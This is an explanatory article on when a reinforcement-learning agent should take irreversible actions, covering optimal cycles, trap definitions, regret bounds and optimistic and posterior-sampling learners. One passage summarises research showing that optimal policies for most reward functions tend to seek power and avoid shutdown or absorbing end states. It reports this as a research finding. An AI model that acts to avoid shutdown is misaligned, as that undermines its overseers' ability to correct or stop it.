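# Irreversible actions in reinforcement learning: when an agent should enter a region it cannot leave

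## What do irreversible, trap and optimal cycle mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent learns by trial and error, which works well as long as it can recover from its errors, but some actions cannot be reversed. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, mention an agent that descends a steep slope and may then be unable to climb back up. If it can't, it has to operate at the bottom from then on, whatever the conditions there.

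If a cautious designer forbade all such moves, the robot would stay out of rich valleys as well as barren ones. So when should an agent enter a region it cannot leave?

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A robot starts at home, where it can follow a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step for as long as it likes. It can also enter a one-way passage that takes ten steps, gives no reward, and ends in a region with no exit. In the good case, the region contains a cycle of three states with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.8 per step. In the bad case, every step there gives a reward of 0.1. The two cases differ only in the region's rewards, so the robot can't learn which case it is in by staying on the home loop.

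### States, policies and two ways of adding up reward

The usual mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The robot's world is an MDP with thirteen states: one for home, nine along the passage and three in the region. It is deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.

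A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The robot has a real choice only at home, where it can stay or leave, so there are two fixed policies to compare. Adding up their rewards does not show which is better, because each policy earns rewards forever and both totals are infinite.

Discounting is one remedy. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and then adds:

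V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The home loop is now worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two situations in which the problem itself determines γ. Early reward may be worth more, as with money that earns interest, or the process may stop at random with probability 1 − γ at every step. Otherwise, the designer has to choose γ, and the choice can change which policy is best.

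The other remedy is to take the average. The gain of a policy from a starting state is its long-run average reward per step:

g = lim (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n grows without bound,

where E stands for the expected value. If the robot leaves home in the good case, its average is 0.72 after a hundred steps and 0.792 after a thousand, and its gain is 0.8. The ten unpaid steps have no effect on the gain at all. Nor would ten million, which is either the attraction of the measure or the main objection to it.

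The two measures converge as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives a value per step. On this scale, the home loop is worth 0.5 for every γ, while leaving in the good case is worth about 0.72 when γ = 0.99 and approaches the gain of 0.8 as γ approaches 1. Every finite MDP also has a policy that is optimal for every γ above some critical value. These policies are called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that they exist.

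### Why the long run is a cycle

Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy in a deterministic environment with N states. After N steps it has made N + 1 state visits, counting the start, so it must have visited some state twice. On the second visit it takes the same action as on the first and reaches the same next state, and so on, so it repeats the steps between the two visits forever.

Every path therefore consists of a lead-in, possibly empty, and a cycle. The lead-in contributes a fixed sum, which vanishes in an infinite average, and what remains is the mean reward round the cycle. Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

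g = (1/|C|) · Σ r(s, a), summed over the state–action pairs (s, a) in C,

where C is the cycle and |C| its length.

Some fixed, deterministic policy always reaches the highest gain, so the agent does not need to vary its behaviour over time or choose actions at random. It also does not need a cycle that crosses itself. A figure of eight consists of two simple loops, and its mean reward is a weighted average of theirs, so one of the loops does at least as well. Tranos and Proutiere prove this for cycles of any shape. A finite graph has finitely many simple loops, so there is a best one among those the agent can reach from its start, and this is the optimal cycle.

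The long-run problem is now to find the best loop and reach it. An agent with a complete map can find it by solving a classic graph problem, the maximum mean cycle problem. *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) uses the term "optimal cycle" in this sense. Efficient algorithms exist, but Howard's policy iteration, a standard algorithm that revises the action in every state at once, can be very slow. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) constructed environments in which it needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. They also proved that a related method, which revises one state at a time, needs only polynomially many. Since the best loop can be computed efficiently from a map, the main difficulties are that the path to it may be irreversible and that the agent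 may have no map.

### Which moves can the agent take back?

An action is irreversible if, after taking it, the agent has no policy that is certain to return it to some earlier state. Suppose the robot goes down a slope and each attempt to climb back up succeeds one time in three. If it can keep trying, it will eventually get back up, so the descent was reversible. If a failed attempt wrecks the robot, the descent was irreversible, even though the robot might have succeeded on its first try.

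Irreversibility also depends on what the agent can do. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) gives the example of someone who breaks a glass and has only some glue to mend it. Classical physics would in principle allow the repair, with a great deal of work, but the agent has no action that performs it. In the running example, the irreversible action is the first step into the passage, and by the tenth step the agent has no decisions left to make.

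Whether an environment contains such actions depends on its graph, that is, on which states lead to which. Theorists sort MDPs accordingly.

| Kind of MDP | A small graph | Can one wrong move lower the best gain still within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | A ⇄ B | No. The agent can always walk back. |
| Weakly communicating | S → A ⇄ B | No. The agent loses S for good, but it does so under every policy. |
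| Multichain, and not weakly communicating | A → B, where the agent may also stay at A or at B | Yes, if staying at A pays more than staying at B. |

In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A weakly communicating MDP has one set of states with this property, which no policy can leave, and possibly other states that every policy eventually leaves for good. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the two notions to Bather (1973) and Platzman (1977). *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives a simple test for whether a deterministic environment is weakly communicating, which is to delete the states that every policy eventually leaves for good and check whether each remaining state can still be reached from every other.

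The middle row of the table shows that an irreversible action need not be harmful. Every action available at S is irreversible, but none of them matters in the long run, because the best gain is the same from all three states. Yu and Heidt point out that the best gain is the same from every state in any weakly communicating MDP.

"Multichain" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, which Dewanto and Gallagher set out, an MDP is multichain if at least one policy creates two or more separate regions in which the process can settle. This includes some harmless cases. For example, if the agent in the first graph could also stay put, the policy "always stay" would keep it wherever it started, but it could still move across the graph by changing its policy. In the loose sense, every MDP is multichain. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses the loose sense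 and treats weakly communicating MDPs as a subset of multichain MDPs.

Irreversible actions are mainly of interest in processes that are not weakly communicating. Such a process may settle in one of several regions, some better than others, with no path back from the worse ones. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is of this kind. The robot's world is an example, since the robot can stay forever either at home or in the region, and it can move from home to the region but not back.

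### Two meanings of "trap"

In ordinary speech, a trap is a place with no way out. A neutral term is "one-way region", meaning a set of states that no policy can leave once the agent is inside. The region at the end of the passage is a one-way region in both the good case and the bad case.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses "trap" differently, for a state that causes lasting loss, not just one the agent cannot leave. Her introductory example has two states. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b sends it to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. The second state is a trap because entering it makes the agent's regret, its shortfall against the best policy, grow in proportion to time.

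Her formal definition attaches to actions. Let V(s, γ) be the highest discounted value that the agent can obtain from state s, rescaled by 1 − γ to a figure per step. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Now let γ approach 1, and call the limits V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a). The actions that avoid traps at s are those with the highest long-run value:

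A⁰(s) = the set of actions a that maximise Q⁰(s, a).

Any action outside this set lowers the best long-run value the agent can still reach. In a deterministic environment, Q⁰(s, a) is the best gain the agent can still reach after taking action a in state s. For the robot at home in the bad case, staying has a Q⁰ of 0.5 and leaving has a Q⁰ of 0.1, so leaving is outside the set. In the good case, leaving has a Q⁰ of 0.8, and no action has a higher one.

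*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) expresses the same idea in terms of an interest rate, 1 − γ, and describes catastrophic actions as those that "lose value to zeroth order in the interest rate". The passage is not catastrophic in this sense. Its ten steps without reward lose 8 units, once, compared with ten steps on the good cycle. Per step, this is a first-order loss of about 8(1 − γ), which disappears as γ approaches 1. The drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in the bad case is a zeroth-order loss because it remains as γ approaches 1.

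Every action that destroys long-run value is irreversible, because an agent that could certainly return to its earlier state could also regain everything it was able to earn there. But some irreversible actions destroy no long-run value. Dai gives the example of pouring cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but which the person pouring wanted to do. He therefore calls an MDP recoverable if the best gain is the same from every state, whether or not the agent can return to every state. The robot's world is recoverable in the good case, where the best gain is 0.8 from both home and inside, and irrecoverable in the bad case, where it is 0.5 from home and 0.1 from inside.

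An agent should avoid harmful traps, which are one-way regions whose best gain is lower than the best gain available before entry. Even the region with a gain of 0.8 would be a harmful trap if the robot could have reached another with a gain of 0.9. Mixing the two senses of "trap" creates an apparent paradox: a sensible agent stays out of traps, the optimal cycle may lie inside a trap, and so a sensible agent may have to give up the optimal cycle. If a trap is a one-way region, the first premise is false, because a robot that cares about the long run should want to enter a good region. If a trap is a loss of long-run value, the second premise is false, because reaching the optimal cycle loses no such value.

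Avoiding harmful traps is not enough to do well. In the good case, staying at home also has a Q⁰ of 0.8, because the robot can still leave at the next step. No single step on the home loop is therefore a mistake by Kosoy's definition, but a robot that stays on the loop forever ends up with 0.5. This is one reason why, in her 2019 paper, she requires a learning agent's adviser to never enter traps and to have some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal for the long term.

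Under Kosoy's definition, nothing counts as a trap if every action eventually leads to the same end state. Suppose each step, at home or away, carries a one-in-a-million chance that the robot breaks down and earns nothing ever after. It is certain to break down eventually, so the long-run value of every action is zero. All actions are then equally good in the limit, and even entering the bad region isn't a trap. The heat death of the universe might be an end state of this sort. The definition can identify traps in such cases only if γ stays fixed at some value below 1, so that what happens before the end still counts.

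With γ fixed, though, traps differ from other mistakes only in degree, according to the fraction of value they lose. Suppose a detour from home takes a hundred steps without reward and then leads back to the loop. The detour is reversible, and the fraction of value it loses goes to zero as γ approaches 1. It loses about 1 percent of the value of staying at home at γ = 0.9999, and about 63 percent at γ = 0.99. When the agent's horizon is this short, a reversible mistake may be nearly as bad as an irreversible one.

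## In a fully known environment, when should an agent enter a region it cannot leave?

Suppose the robot knows every state, where every action leads and the reward for every step. It then knows whether it is in the good case or the bad case. It should enter the region if the best cycle inside has a higher gain than anything it can reach by staying out, and if it will run long enough to make up for the reward it loses on the way there.

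### Two equations, solved in order

In a multichain MDP, the best gain can differ from state to state, so the conditions for an optimal policy come in two parts. Let g(s) be the best gain from state s, let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and let r(s, a) be the reward. The gain equation is

g(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · g(s′).

In words, the best gain from a state is the best gain still within reach after the best action. Let A*(s) be the set of actions that attain this maximum. These are the actions that preserve the best reachable gain, and they are the same as the trap-avoiding actions in Kosoy's definition. The relative-value equation then chooses among them:

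g(s) + h(s) = max over actions a in A*(s) of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) }.

Here h(s) is the relative value of state s. If two states have the same gain, the difference in their h values is the extra total reward the agent collects over its lifetime by starting in one rather than the other. Yu and Heidt note that a policy has the best possible gain from every state if it picks actions from A* that attain the maximum in the relative-value equation.

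In the bad case, staying is the only action in A* at home, even if going through the door to the passage gave a bonus of 1,000. If the robot left, it would lose 0.4 per step from then on, and the total loss would exceed the bonus after about 2,500 steps.

In the good case, A* contains both staying and leaving, so a robot that used only the gain equation might never leave. The relative-value equation prevents this. If h is zero where the robot enters the cycle, then h at home is −8 if the robot leaves at once, because each of the ten steps in the passage earns 0.8 less than the gain. Each extra step on the home loop earns 0.5, which is 0.3 less than the gain, and returns the robot to where it started, so waiting one step lowers the total to −8.3.

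The order of the two equations matters because h has no common zero across regions with different gains. In the bad case, adding 1,000 to h everywhere in the passage and the region would leave both equations true. Comparing h across the boundary is meaningful only when the gains on both sides are equal.

The standard theory does not penalize irreversibility itself, because neither equation has a term for whether the agent can come back. An irreversible action is worse for the agent only if it lowers g, or if it lowers h when the gains are tied. A designer can add a penalty for irreversible side effects, but that changes the rewards. An agent that is unsure what the region contains may have good reason to wait, but with a correct map and correct rewards, a robot in the good case should go in immediately.

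### From a large map to a stay-or-leave decision

The robot's world is small enough to solve by hand. For larger environments, Yu and Heidt build on Bather's 1973 decomposition, which splits any finite MDP into sets of states where the agent could stay forever and states it can only pass through.

The procedure first finds every set of states that no policy can leave and within which the agent can get from any state to any other. The robot's world has one such set, the three states of the region, which forms level 0. The procedure then sets aside the states from which the agent is certain to end up in level 0 whatever it does, which are the nine states of the passage. It deletes every action that could lead out of the remaining states, then starts again on those states. Here only home remains, and deleting the step into the passage leaves it with just its own loop. Home is therefore a class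 by itself at level 1, and the deleted step is its exit.

The decomposition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on the rewards or the exact probabilities, so it is the same in the good case and the bad case. Wherever a fixed policy settles, that place is inside one of the classes, and for every class, some policy settles there.

The agent now works out the best gain it could get by remaining in each class forever. For home this is 0.5, and for the region it is 0.8 or 0.1. What is left is a stopping problem, in which each class shrinks to a single state. There the agent can stop, and collect a one-time reward equal to the best gain inside the class, or it can take an exit and collect nothing yet. The value of a class C is

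V(C) = max { best gain inside C, best expected V after an exit from C }.

Classes at level 0 have no exits, so their value is the gain inside, and the agent can compute the values of higher levels from these. In the good case, V(home) is the larger of 0.5 and 0.8, so the robot leaves. In the bad case, it is the larger of 0.5 and 0.1, so the robot stays.

The formula also covers less obvious cases. If the passage led to the good or the bad region with equal probability, leaving would be worth 0.45 and the robot should stay. If the region yielded only 0.3 but had an exit to another region that yielded 0.9, the robot should still enter, because it could pass through to the second region, which makes the first region's value 0.9.

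Yu and Heidt sort classes by whether remaining is better, leaving is better, or the two tie. They would tie in the robot's world if the region also had a gain of 0.5. The stopping problem then does not determine the decision, which depends on the rewards along the way.

### Learning the answer from the graph and samples

Schweitzer and Ohno used this stopping problem in the 1980s to plan with a complete model. Yu and Heidt's algorithms need only the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each state and action, and they estimate the rest from sampled steps.

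The base algorithm runs two kinds of Q-learning side by side. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and after each sampled step it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Inside each class, the algorithm uses a version that also subtracts a running estimate of the gain, which keeps the value estimates from growing without limit. It uses ordinary Q-learning to solve the stopping problem, with the current gain estimates as the rewards for stopping. The algorithm then combines the results into a policy for the original environment: where stopping has the highest estimated value, the agent follows the best policy found for that class, and elsewhere it goes to the chosen exit and takes it.

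Yu and Heidt proved that, with probability 1, the gain estimates converge to the true values and, after some finite time, the policy has the best possible gain from every state. The algorithm does not indicate when that time has been reached. This is a serious gap when actions are irreversible, because a policy from the early, inaccurate stage may send the agent into the wrong region, with no way to leave.

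A single run through a multichain environment may never visit some regions, so the algorithm may need many runs or a simulator to collect its samples. It suits an agent that can practise both inside and outside the region it cannot leave before making the real decision. Requiring the transition graph is less restrictive in that setting, because a simulator's code often shows which outcomes are possible even when their probabilities are hard to calculate. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but they leave this to future work.

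Another weakness is that the gain ignores rewards and penalties along the way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can earn an average reward of 2/3 by circling among three states, or leave for a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. From one of the three states, it can reach that final state directly, with a penalty of K, or by a detour that collects a reward of 2. Both routes have a gain of 1, however large K is, and the base algorithm prefers the direct one because it is shorter.

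Two extended algorithms address this. One approximately solves the relative-value equation for the whole environment. The other approximates the bias, a particular choice of h that ranks policies of equal gain by the reward they collect before settling. Both accept actions whose long-run value is within a small tolerance of the best. For the equation-solving version, Yu and Heidt proved that the eventual loss in gain is at most the tolerance times the expected number of exits and pass-through states before the agent settles. Small errors can therefore add up along a chain of one-way steps, but the loss is zero if the tolerance is small enough.

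Yu and Heidt tested the algorithms on 100 randomly generated multichain MDPs with between 20 and 147 states. Within 750,000 rounds of updates, the base algorithm's policies achieved a gain within 0.01 of the best from about 96 percent of states on average. The bias version came close to this, and the equation-solving version did slightly worse. In rewards earned before settling, both extended algorithms stayed near the exact optimum in almost all environments, while the base algorithm sometimes did very badly. In the worst environment, it collected an average of about −1,380 before settling, because its shortest paths ran through states with rewards of −5 to −8 per step. The best policy took other paths, some of which gave rewards as high as 10 per step.

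Yu and Heidt describe these results as preliminary, and the environments are small. Each round also updated every action in every state in turn, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a robot, because it can only be in one place at a time. The experiments show that the method can find the right regions when it has data from all of them.

### How long must the agent run for entry to pay?

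Since the gain ignores the length of the passage, an agent with a limited future needs a different calculation.

Suppose the robot has n steps left. Staying earns 0.5n. Leaving earns nothing for ten steps and then 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in rotation, or 2.4 per round. With 26 steps left, the robot has sixteen paid steps in the region, which make five full rounds and one extra step:

5 × 2.4 + 1.0 = 13.0, against 26 × 0.5 = 13.0 for staying.

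The break-even point is between 25 and 27 remaining steps. With 25 steps left, leaving earns 12.0 and staying earns 12.5, but with 27 left, leaving earns 13.8 and staying earns 13.5. Every reward on the cycle is above the 0.5 per step that the robot earns by staying, so each additional step increases the advantage of leaving, and the robot gains nothing by waiting at home first.

With discounting, the robot should leave if the value per step of leaving is above 0.5. That value is

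γ¹⁰ · (1 + 0.8γ + 0.6γ²) / (1 + γ + γ²).

The factor γ¹⁰ discounts for the ten-step delay. The fraction is a weighted average of the three rewards, slightly above 0.8 because the largest reward comes first. The product is 0.618 × 0.806 = 0.498 at γ = 0.953, which is just too small, and 0.624 × 0.806 = 0.503 at γ = 0.954, so the threshold for γ is about 0.9533.

| How the robot counts | Stay at home | Leave for the good region |
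|---|---|---|
| Total over 20 steps | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Total over 26 steps | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Total over 100 steps | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The same reasoning gives rough rules for other cases. Let L be the number of unpaid steps on the way in, and ignore the order of the rewards on the cycle. Entry then pays if

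γ^L > (gain outside) / (gain inside),

or, with a finite horizon, if the number of steps left is more than

L × (gain inside) / (gain inside − gain outside).

For the robot, these approximations give a threshold of 0.954 for γ and 26.7 steps for the horizon, close to the exact figures. If the passage took a hundred steps, γ would have to be above 0.995. If it took ten million, the robot would need about 27 million steps to collect more reward than it would by staying home. The robot also needs more time when the advantage is small. If the home loop gave a reward of 0.79 instead of 0.5, even the ten-step passage would take about 800 steps to justify.

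A designer who picks γ = 0.95 out of habit therefore keeps this robot at home, whatever the map shows about its long-run prospects.

### How often is the best cycle behind a one-way boundary?

An agent that fully knows its environment can work out whether to enter a region it cannot leave. The question matters more to a designer who has to decide in advance whether to forbid irreversible actions, and who may know how the environment's states connect but not the rewards.

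A symmetry argument gives a first estimate of how often an agent should enter a region it cannot leave. Suppose the agent can reach n separate cycles, k of them in the region, and the average reward of each cycle is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each cycle is then equally likely to be the best, so the region contains the best one with probability k/n. If nine of ten cycles are in the region, entering is the right choice with probability 9/10.

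*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a more general version of this argument. It examines what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions, and especially whether most goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

The proof swaps rewards. Suppose home has a single one-state loop, and a one-way region has three such loops, A, B and C. If an assignment of rewards makes the home loop the best, exchanging the rewards of home and A makes A the best, so the agent should enter. Different assignments stay different after the exchange, so each assignment that favours staying has its own partner that favours entering, and at least as many assignments favour entering as staying. The proof doesn't assume that the rewards are independent, but its conclusion is weaker than k/n. It shows only that, among all the ways of shuffling a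 given set of rewards over the states, the larger set of cycles contains the best cycle at least as often as the smaller set does.

The theorem requires the larger set to contain an exact copy of the smaller one. The robot's own region does not qualify, because its only cycle has three states and the home loop has one. Cycle length matters for the k/n formula too. An average of three random rewards varies less than a single reward, so long cycles are less likely to be exceptionally good. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a one-state loop beats nine separate three-state cycles about 25 percent of the time, rather than the 10 percent the formula gives.

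The argument does not always favour entry. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game, and Turner and colleagues treat the "game over" screen as a state the player can never leave. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other cycles, so for most reward functions it is best not to die. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the theorem with a similar example, in which most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a single inescapable end state. The answer depends on how many cycles lie on each side of the boundary. Turner and colleagues write that forks between two separate sets of cycles are "reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions".

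Entering can be right even though it always gives up options. In a one-way street of five states, an agent can stay in each state forever or move on to the next. If the five rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the best state lies beyond the first with probability 4/5, so moving on from the first state is usually optimal. An agent that knows the rewards loses nothing by giving up states it would not choose. Moving on still lowers the agent's power, which Turner and colleagues measure as the value it could obtain on average over many possible reward functions. With uniform rewards and no discounting, power is 5/6 in the first state and 4/5 in the second.

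The k/n estimate's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent. In real environments, neighbouring states tend to be similar; if one part of a valley is barren, the rest usually is too. If all nine cycles in the region shared a single random reward, the region and home would each have one draw, and the probability would fall from 9/10 to 1/2.

The number of cycles also depends on how the map divides the region into states. Suppose the region has a lamp, and the map lists every state there twice, once with the lamp on and once with it off. The nine cycles become at least eighteen, and the formula gives at least 18/19, even though the lamp is unlikely to matter to the robot's goal.

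Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats all shuffles of the rewards alike, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It is hard to say in general whether designed rewards favor entering the region more or less often than shuffled ones do. Someone who builds a household robot will probably put the rewards inside the house, but a puzzle game designer may put the treasure behind a door that locks.

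Generated test environments cannot settle this question, because their makers also choose the rewards. In Yu and Heidt's 100 environments, leaving was strictly better in about 35 percent of classes, remaining was strictly better in about 26 percent, and the rest were ties. But they gave extra reward to some levels of the hierarchy and deliberately created many of the ties, so these percentages reflect how the environments were generated.

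The theorem also requires exact copies, which random events can easily destroy. If Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, a living player might have no policy that was certain to reach any particular final screen, so no outcome available to that player would be as certain as immediate death. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to satisfy, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

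The length of the journey doesn't affect the cycle-counting theorem, which is about average reward, but it matters when rewards are discounted. Suppose there is one loop at home and nine one-state loops in the region, with the ten-step passage between them, and all the loops have independent uniform rewards. As γ approaches 1, the probability that the robot should enter approaches 90 percent. At γ = 0.95, the delay multiplies the value of everything in the region by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the probability drops to 54 percent.

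## Why can trial and error not settle which region is good?

A robot with a correct map can calculate whether to enter. Without a map, the usual method in reinforcement learning is to try the unknown option and observe the reward, which works well if the agent can come back. Suppose the robot could walk the passage in both directions. It could go in, collect one reward and, if the region was bad, walk home. The trip would take 21 steps and earn 0.1, while the home loop would have earned 10.5 in the same time. The robot would lose 10.4 units of reward only once, however long it ran afterwards.

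With a one-way passage, the robot still learns which case it is in after one step inside, but by then it can't use the answer.

### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest form of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand shows which is which.

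The usual measure of success is regret, here the agent's shortfall against the best policy from the same start. Let the two rewards be 1 and 0, and let the agent run for T steps after its choice. There are two possible environments, one in which action 1 leads to Heaven and one in which action 2 does. The agent has to choose before it has any data, so its probability p of choosing action 1 is the same in both. Its expected regret is

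(1 − p)T if action 1 leads to Heaven, and pT if action 2 does.

The regrets in the two environments add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives exactly T/2 in both environments, and no algorithm has a better worst case. Learning normally means that regret is sublinear, so regret per step goes to zero as T grows, but here it stays at one half for every T.

More choices make the problem worse. If one of k actions leads to Heaven and the rest to Hell, the worst-case regret is at least (1 − 1/k)T. If the agent has to pass ten two-way forks in a row, each with Hell on one side, no strategy can guarantee more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through.

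A more intelligent agent has the same problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior belief over all computable environments. They defined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The same construction works against any agent whose first action is predictable. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already shown that no universal agent, including AIXI, can approach the best achievable reward in every environment.

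Maillard and colleagues (2019) state in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* that sublinear regret is provably impossible in multichain MDPs as a class. They address this by letting the agent request outside information, and in many such MDPs the amount it needs grows only logarithmically with T. Plaut and colleagues sort approaches to the problem into three groups. Researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask for help.

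A worst case may be too pessimistic a standard, since real environments are not built to defeat a particular agent. An agent that thinks action 1 is probably the good one should take it, and it will usually do well if its beliefs are accurate. The derivation shows only that the agent cannot get those beliefs by trying the two actions, so they have to come from another source.

### The robot's best guarantee

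Unlike the agent in Heaven or Hell, the robot can stay at home. Compared with the best policy, it loses 0.3 per step if the case is good and it stays, and 0.4 per step if the case is bad and it enters.

Let F be the expected fraction of the T steps that the robot spends inside the region, leaving the passage out of account. Everything the robot sees before it arrives is the same in both cases, so F is also the same in both. Its expected regret is

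0.3(1 − F)T in the good case, and 0.4FT in the bad case.

The two losses are equal when F = 3/7, at about 0.171T each. A larger F raises the loss in the bad case and a smaller F raises it in the good case, so every strategy loses at least 0.171 per step in one of them. The robot can keep its loss to this minimum by entering at the start with probability 3/7. If it knows T, it can instead stay home for four sevenths of the run and then enter for certain. The robot learns nothing by waiting, which is just another way to set F to 3/7. In a long run, the steps without reward in the passage again make no difference to the loss per step.

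Over a million steps, the guaranteed worst-case loss is about 171,000 units, or 0.17 per step, compared with a total of 10.4 units with a two-way passage. The home loop reduces the loss. If the robot instead had to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a gain of 0.8 and the other to a gain of 0.1, tossing a coin would lose 0.35 per step on average.

In general, let G be the loss per step from staying out of a good region and L the loss per step from entering a bad one. The robot should enter with probability G/(G + L), and the loss it can't avoid is GL/(G + L) per step. If the bad region's reward were 0.49, almost as much as home, the robot would enter with probability 0.97 and lose at most 0.01 per step. These probabilities limit the loss in either case but don't estimate how likely the good case is. A robot with evidence about that should use it.

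### Why optimistic agents walk in

Standard learning algorithms do not hedge in this way, and many follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Dai describes a well-known example, UCRL2, which keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability and narrows the ranges as data comes in. It picks the most favourable environment within those ranges, follows the policy that would be best there, and later repeats this with more data.

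If the favourable guess is right, the agent does well. If it is wrong, the agent gets less than it expected and corrects the guess. In a communicating MDP, the cost of a wrong guess is limited by the time it takes to walk back. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, quote the resulting regret bound, which up to logarithmic factors is

D · S · √(A · T)

for S states and A actions. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, when the agent takes the fastest route. This bound is sublinear. But no route leads from the robot's region back to its home, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

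Good learners rely heavily on being able to move between regions. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) studied environments where every state can be reached from every other. They proved that a consistent learner in such an environment must visit all the optimal regions more than the suboptimal ones, so it has to travel between the optimal regions if there are several.

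An optimistic robot at home assumes that the unvisited region gives the maximum reward, so it leaves at once whether the region is good or bad. This is ideal if the region is good, but if it is bad, the robot loses 0.4 per step forever, more than twice the 0.171 that hedging guarantees. The robot leaves even when evidence shows that the region is probably bad, as long as the good case remains plausible.

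Ortner (2008), in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, explains that optimism works because an agent whose hypothesis holds up "is doing rather well", and an agent whose hypothesis fails can move on. The robot can refute its optimism about the region only by entering it, and then it cannot leave.

Ortner's own examples concern optimism that the agent can never refute. An agent starts in a state s₁, and none of its actions leads to the only other state, s₂. The agent has never seen s₂, so it assumes that s₂ gives the maximum reward and that it could stay there. It can't distinguish an impossible transition from a very rare one. With an infinite horizon, even the smallest chance of reaching s₂ seems worth any number of attempts, so the agent keeps trying to get there instead of taking the action with the highest reward. Ortner suggests that the same flaw affects Pascal's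 wager, which relies on a chance of heaven that nobody can disprove.

The agent can't avoid this by ignoring every state it has never visited. In a second example, it starts in s₂, where both of its actions lead permanently to s₁. Because it has visited s₂ but tried only one action there, it keeps trying to return to test the other. An optimistic agent in a harmful trap can therefore also waste time looking for an exit that doesn't exist. Discounting limits this search, because the agent can calculate how many failed attempts are worth making.

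### Why posterior sampling walks in too

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, uses probabilities instead of best cases. The agent keeps a probability for each possible environment, draws one environment at random according to those probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. It therefore tries each policy with about the same probability that it assigns to that policy being the best.

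Suppose the robot gives the good case a probability of 1 percent. Entering has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.107, far below the 0.5 at home. But each draw has a 1 percent chance of picking the good case, which makes the robot enter. Staying at home produces no evidence, so that chance never falls. The robot has probably entered after 69 draws, and the probability is above 99 percent after 459. If it draws once every hundred steps, it will probably have entered within 7,000 steps. The robot's belief was reasonable throughout, but repeatedly acting on random draws from it made permanent harm likely.

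In reversible environments, the same habit only loses the agent some reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a choice between one action that gives a reward slightly below 1 and n others, of which exactly one gives 1 and the rest give 0. If n is 100 and the first action gives 0.99, an agent that maximizes expected reward may settle for the 0.99 and lose 1 unit over 100 steps. Posterior sampling tries about 50 of the others first and loses about 50 units. It has then found the best action and can use it forever, which is why theorists like the method. An agent that falls into a harmful trap during the search never gets to use the best action.

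### Criteria that count a trapped agent as optimal

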